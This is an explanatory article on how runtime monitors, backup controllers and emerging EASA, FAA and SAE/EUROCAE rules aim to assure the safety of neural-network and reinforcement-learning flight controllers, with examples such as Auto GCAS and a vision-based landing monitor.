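The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. They feared that pilots would switch off a system that took over too often. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably be enough. For a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers defined a takeover as a nuisance if it came 1.5 seconds or more before the last moment at which a recovery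 would still clear the ground.

In the dive above, the aircraft loses 150 metres of height in 1.5 seconds. Auto GCAS should therefore take over between 387 and 237 metres, and the margins for errors in speed, position and terrain have to fit within those 150 metres.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Such counts depend partly on judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. The US Navy now plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers,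 according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

This is strong evidence that a simple backup can rescue an aircraft from an unreliable controller. But Auto GCAS handles only one kind of failure, in which a working aircraft is heading for the ground. A learned controller might also stall the aircraft or make it oscillate, and Auto GCAS doesn't activate when the jet is too slow or its angle of attack is too high. Engineers would need other monitors and recoveries for those failures.

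### Who proves the backup?

Runtime assurance still requires someone to prove that the backup works. Proving this for a single roll and pull-up is much easier than proving anything about a large network, but a more capable backup may be as hard to prove as the controller it is meant to replace.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the backup doesn't need to be proven safe in advance if software checks its plans during the flight. For example, the backup might propose a ten-second plan that ends with the aircraft flying in a safe circle. The software stores the plan if it passes the check, and the aircraft can follow the rest of it if the next plan fails. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.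 The proof still depends on a correct model of the aircraft and a working checker.

The barrier function can also be a neural network, which then needs verifying. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a way to do this during operation. A monitor calculates which states the system could reach in the next few seconds and checks the function only where it matters for those states. The method was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another satellite. For one network, with eight layers of 16 units, verification in advance had not finished after two hours. Checking during the approach took less than 16 of the 100 milliseconds between commands on average, even when the monitor looked 20 seconds ahead.

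For a larger network that had already failed verification, the monitor gave warnings in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Some of these warnings may have been needless, because the monitor considers every state the satellite could reach, including many that it never would. The guarantee also requires every check to finish on time, which an average check time can't show. Henzinger and colleagues add that if the system is close to the edge of the safe set, the fail-safe may act too late.

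### When the sensors are wrong

The monitor often relies on the same sensors as the controller. If the altimeter in the dive reads 100 metres too high, the pull-up begins 100 metres too low, and even a perfect backup can't correct for that error.

After an F-16V disappeared off Taiwan in January 2026, lawmakers urged the air force to install Auto GCAS sooner. The air force has since said a computer failure could have caused the crash, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) pointed out that Auto GCAS gets its data from the mission computer, so it can't act if that computer fails.

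Bad data can also make the backup dangerous. With a faulty navigation system, Auto GCAS might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Its failure monitors therefore keep it from activating when they detect a fault, which leaves the pilot without protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that learned components often fail together, so adding more copies of one may not help much. A backup that uses a different kind of sensor is less likely to share the fault.

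Sometimes the monitor can detect bad data by checking it against known facts. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check for a camera pointed at the runway during an approach. A neural network locates the four corners of the runway in each image and estimates the uncertainty of each location. Other software then finds the aircraft position and attitude that best explain the four corners. Since the runway's real dimensions are known, the software can calculate where the corners should appear from that position and attitude. The monitor rejects the result if the calculated corners are too far from the network's locations, given the estimated uncertainty.

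On 1,261 test images, three versions of the network had average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. Valentin and colleagues then tested the monitor with one of these versions by simulating a 184-metre error in the location of the far end of the runway. The monitor's error score clearly separated these cases from normal ones. The network was slightly overconfident, and they suggest increasing its uncertainty estimates by about 20% for safety-critical use. They also call for more tests on real-world images.

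Four corners give the monitor eight coordinates, but it must solve for six unknowns in position and attitude, so only two coordinates' worth of information is left for detecting errors. If all four corners are wrong in the same way, perhaps because the camera is misaligned, a false position can fit them perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this kind of error. Even when the monitor does reject the camera's measurements, the aircraft still needs another way to land, or enough height to climb away.

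### Needless takeovers

A cautious monitor takes over in situations the learned controller could have handled. If engineers add a large margin for every uncertainty, the aircraft may fly on the backup much of the time and lose the performance that justified using a learned controller.

Control may also keep switching back and forth between the two controllers. Suppose the learned controller always steers the aircraft toward the edge of the safe set and the backup always steers it away. The aircraft stays safe but never settles, so the safety proof doesn't guarantee stability. Rapid switching can also wear out the actuators. Auto GCAS reduces this problem by holding its manoeuvre until the jet is on a collision-free course.

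Another option is to train the learned controller with the monitor switched on, so it can learn to avoid takeovers. Hobbs and colleagues say the best way to do this is still a research question. If the reward doesn't penalise takeovers, the controller could learn to rely on them, and the backup would then take over more often in service.

### Nowhere safe to go

Avoiding one danger can lead an aircraft into another. If it has separate monitors for the ground and for forbidden airspace, the software may avoid the ground first and take the aircraft into the forbidden airspace. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that such systems cost much more and take longer to develop.

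The usual recovery isn't available in some phases of flight. Auto GCAS doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling. A landing aircraft has to approach the ground, and it is too slow for a hard pull-up. At 1.3 times its stall speed, a typical approach speed, it can pull at most about 1.7 g, or 0.7 g net of gravity. Suppose it is flying at 70 metres per second and a bad command has put it into a 10-degree descent. With the same one-second delay as before, it loses 12 metres before it responds and 11 metres in the pull-up, a total of 23 metres, which is more height than an aircraft has just before touchdown. A faster monitor would help, but for the last moments of a landing, engineers need either evidence that the learned controller itself is safe or a conventional controller that is already flying the aircraft.

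## What do regulators propose to ask of learned controllers?

In the last moments of a landing, a backup has no room to recover, so an authority would need evidence about the learned controller itself. For ordinary software, much of that evidence is the trail from requirements to code, which a trained network doesn't have. EASA proposes to use "learning assurance" instead. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, this means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. The developer also has to show that the trained model meets its requirements, is robust, and performs well on inputs it was not trained on.

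### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and up the right side from tests of the code to tests of the aircraft. EASA adds a second V for the data and training, making a W. Developers first train a model and verify it on the ground, then install it on the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

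Suppose a developer wants a neural network to imitate a model predictive controller that flies well but takes too long to calculate each command. The developer first defines the operational design domain, which is the set of speeds, altitudes, loadings, weather and faults that the network has to handle. The training data are aircraft states from that domain, each paired with the slow controller's command. The developer checks that the commands are correct and that the data have no gaps, such as missing low-speed examples with the centre of gravity far back. The developer then records which data, software and settings were used for each version of the network.

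The network's weights stay fixed after training. The developer tests the network on states not used in training and has to state a numerical limit on its error for new inputs (objective LM-04 in EASA's guidance). Robustness tests measure how the network's commands respond to sensor noise, small input errors and unusual conditions.

Moving the network to the aircraft can introduce new errors. The onboard computer might store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding changes each one by up to about 0.004. A unit that sums 64 weighted inputs, each between −1 and 1, could then be off by as much as 0.25. The developer has to show that such changes don't degrade the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that this requires checking the whole installed system or its software, because checking the components separately can't establish it.

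### Which steps limit the error?

| Step | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Where the other evidence applies, but no limit on error |
| Data checks | That the examples are correct and have no known gaps, but no limit on error |
| Training records | Which data and settings produced the network, but no limit on error |
| Generalisation claim | A limit on the average error, at a stated confidence, if flight resembles the data |
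| Robustness tests | A limit on the worst error if a verifier covers a whole region, otherwise only results for the cases tried |
| Transfer check | A limit on how far the installed network can differ from the trained one, if engineers calculate it for every input |

The steps that set no limit on the network's behavior can still catch mistakes. In 1999, NASA's F-15 flew with a network trained on data for the wrong engine nozzles. Checking which aircraft the data described could have caught the mistake before the first flight. But even if a developer did all the checks and kept perfect records, the network might still command full nose-up elevator in one corner of the flight envelope.

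The generalisation claim is harder to support for a controller than for a camera system. A network that fails to read a runway sign doesn't change the next image, but one that gives a poor elevator command puts the aircraft in a slightly different state. Further errors can take the aircraft to states that the slow controller would never have reached, so the training data don't include them. A low average error on the slow controller's flights therefore doesn't guarantee a low error on the network's own. Developers can avoid this problem by letting the network fly and counting each whole flight as one trial. The limit then applies to failures per flight, and they need many flights.

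None of these steps proves stability, so engineers would still have to calculate stability margins or find a Lyapunov function for the control loop. EASA does not promise complete proof either. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of its latest guidance, explains that developers can't check every behaviour of a learning system, so the aim is to bound and manage the uncertainty.

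### Where the European rules stand

EASA has no finished rules for learned controllers. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which it describes as a set of usable objectives but not definitive guidance. EASA can still apply these objectives by writing them into the special conditions for approving a particular project.

EASA (2026) grades AI systems by the role they leave to people. Level 1 systems help a person who makes the decisions, Level 2 systems take decisions or actions under human oversight, and Level 3 systems can operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

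These levels don't measure how much harm a failure could do. A learned controller that the pilot can switch off might count as Level 2, yet one bad command near the ground could destroy the aircraft. EASA therefore also uses the development levels A to E. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers), and none at Level A or B. The imitation network learns from examples, but it moves the elevator, so its failure could be catastrophic and it would normally need Level A. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to do the same job would meet neither condition.

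An independent backup might make it possible to approve a learned controller. If an accident requires both the controller and the backup to go wrong, existing practice lets developers build the backup to Level A and the controller to Level C. EASA doesn't allow a lower level merely because a network is part of a larger system, so the developer would have to show that the backup is independent and can act in time, which would be hardest to show for a landing.

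On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The rules cover AI that assists people and AI that cooperates with them. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, bases the rules on Issue 02, which does not fully address reinforcement learning.

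EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. That proposal was still to come on 10 September 2026, when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on the programme. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

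The guidance has changed faster than the rules. On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and symbolic AI (programs that reason from explicit knowledge), and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* summarises Issue 03 as making assurance depend on whether the training data, scenarios or knowledge base are correct, complete and representative. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the scenarios are usually simulated flights. An authority would therefore have to judge whether the simulator resembles the aircraft, and whether it produces each kind of gust and fault often enough for the policy to learn from them. It would also have to examine the reward, because Austin's search evolved guidance laws that crashed early, and perfect training records would not have made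 them safer.

Issue 03 also includes net safety benefit, under which EASA could lower a system's required development level by one if the system makes operations safer overall. The reduction is never available for the most catastrophic failures, so it might help a collision-warning system more than a controller that moves the elevator.

EASA would also accept experience from "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal operations to gather data. NASA did much the same when it recorded the F-15 network's output before connecting it. For a controller, though, shadow operation shows only which commands it would have given while something else flew the aircraft, so it can't reveal an oscillation that the controller would have caused.

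### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA is starting from individual products. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, keeps the existing approval process wherever that process works. The FAA wants to begin with functions whose failure would do little harm, and to gain experience on drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights. It will limit the initial approvals to "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service. This would exclude "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, including adaptive controllers like the one on NASA's F-15.

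If the existing process doesn't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree in an "issue paper" on what evidence the project needs. In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed what it wants to know about a finished model:

- how closely its output matches the data
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating conditions
- its expected error, and how confident the developer is in that figure
- how much its output changes when an input changes slightly
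- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The sensitivity figure could help prove stability. In the earlier example, the plant by itself halves the deviation at every step, and the loop was stable because software limited each command to 0.4 times the deviation. A network would not need that software if it commands zero at zero deviation and its command never changes by more than 0.4 times the change in deviation. But the proof also requires the plant's equation, and the sensitivity limit must hold for every input. Measurements at a sample of inputs could miss a narrow region where the command changes steeply.

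Under EASA's approach, developers know before they start training what evidence to collect. The framework also covers air traffic control, so the two fields can share methods. But EASA has to write objectives for systems that nobody has yet taken through approval. The FAA can base its requirements on real products and correct its mistakes while their consequences are small. Applicants have to negotiate the evidence for each new kind of function, though, and experience with a system that advises pilots may not help much with one that keeps an aircraft stable.

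The FAA's list is closer to what engineers need to know about a flight controller, because it deals more with the model that will fly than with how the developer made it. It still leaves out the equations that describe the aircraft, and nobody can establish stability without them.

### A joint standard, still in draft

If the two authorities demand different evidence, manufacturers may have to do much of the work twice. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE (G-34/WG-114) has been working since 2019 to prevent this. Its standard, ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, would do for trained models what DO-178C does for ordinary software. It uses the W-shaped process and leaves implementation of the finished model to the existing software and hardware standards.

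The first issue covers only supervised learning with weights that stay fixed in service, and only Level C or below, according to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in issue 2. Bezzecchi and colleagues say there is no agreement yet on guidance for Levels A and B.

Both authorities had reservations about the draft. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late for its own rulemaking. The FAA objected that the draft emphasised the development process over evaluation of the finished model, a concern also behind its list.

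The schedule has slipped as well. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The committee aims to report in June 2027 on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, so a finished standard for policies like Marquis and Farhood's is unlikely before then.

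### Has anyone approved a learned function?

The clearest progress is on Collins Aerospace's Level D network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the FAA have agreed on how to show compliance, and their agreement can apply to several kinds of equipment approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, do not report that any equipment containing the network has received final approval.

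In Europe, the first approval may go to a system that detects other aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said an AI-based traffic detection system could be certified early in 2026. EASA would continue to assess its safety in service. CAPA does not name the system, but Daedalean's PilotEye fits the description. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported in October 2025 that PilotEye was going through FAA and EASA certification at the same time. There seems to have been no announcement since then that either authority has certified it.

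PilotEye looks for birds, gliders, parachutes and other hazards, and alerts the pilot. It supplements existing traffic-avoidance equipment, and the pilot may still see a glider that it misses. Approving it would set an important precedent for the data checks and the generalisation claim. But neither PilotEye nor the altitude adviser moves a control surface, so neither can make an aircraft oscillate.

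### Would these methods find the bad corner?

Reinforcement learning needs its own safety assurance methods because a policy has no list of correct commands to learn from. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) proposes AMLAS-RL, which adapts a University of York method called AMLAS. Developers using AMLAS derive safety requirements for a trained model from the hazards of the whole system, then collect evidence at each stage of development and combine it into an argument that the model is safe enough.

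AMLAS-RL addresses a weakness in the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the average return. Suppose one policy scores 100 points on almost every flight but crashes on one in 10,000 and loses 5,000 points when it does, so its average is about 99.5. Another policy never crashes and always scores 99. Training favours the first policy because its average is higher. A separate safety requirement could rule that policy out, if the tests reveal the crash.

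*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA, an existing hazard analysis method. Analysts divide the task into subtasks and ask when a command could be unsafe, for instance because it comes too late or lasts too long. They work out how each unsafe command could lead to an accident, then change the training to prevent it. They repeat these steps until the policy meets the safety criteria. The paper applies the method to a drone that learns to navigate and land.

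We can compare these methods using Marquis and Farhood's drone. Under their simplest policy, it strayed much further from its path when the rudder jumped between positions than when it was stuck, as in training. For the comparison, we suppose that nobody had thought to test a jumping rudder.

Learning assurance would probably not have revealed the problem. If stuck surfaces were the only faults listed in the operating conditions, the data could be complete, the generalisation claim correct and the robustness tests successful. The approval would not cover a jumping rudder, but the policy would still be flying the aircraft if one occurred. AMLAS-RL would reveal the problem if the developers' hazard analysis included a fault that changes in flight. RL-STPA has a somewhat better chance, because an analyst who asks how a correct command could come too late may well think of a rudder that moves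 again before the policy has adjusted. The analyst still has to think of that case, however, and the cycle ends once the policy meets the criteria people have written.

Developers can also list the right operating conditions and still never test the combination that causes a failure. Suppose a certain gust and a certain loading are both listed, and a policy fails whenever they coincide, which happens on one flight in 10,000. A thousand random test flights would have a 90% chance of missing the combination, and 10,000 would still have a 37% chance.

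Some failures come from the network itself. One of Marquis and Farhood's other designs coped with a jumping rudder at two settings of its rank but flew far off its path at a setting between them. A hazard analysis could have identified the jumping rudder as a danger, but not which network would fail. Retraining creates the same difficulty for RL-STPA. Each cycle changes weights that the policy may use in every condition, so a fix for one scenario can cause a failure in another, and developers have to repeat the earlier tests on the new network.
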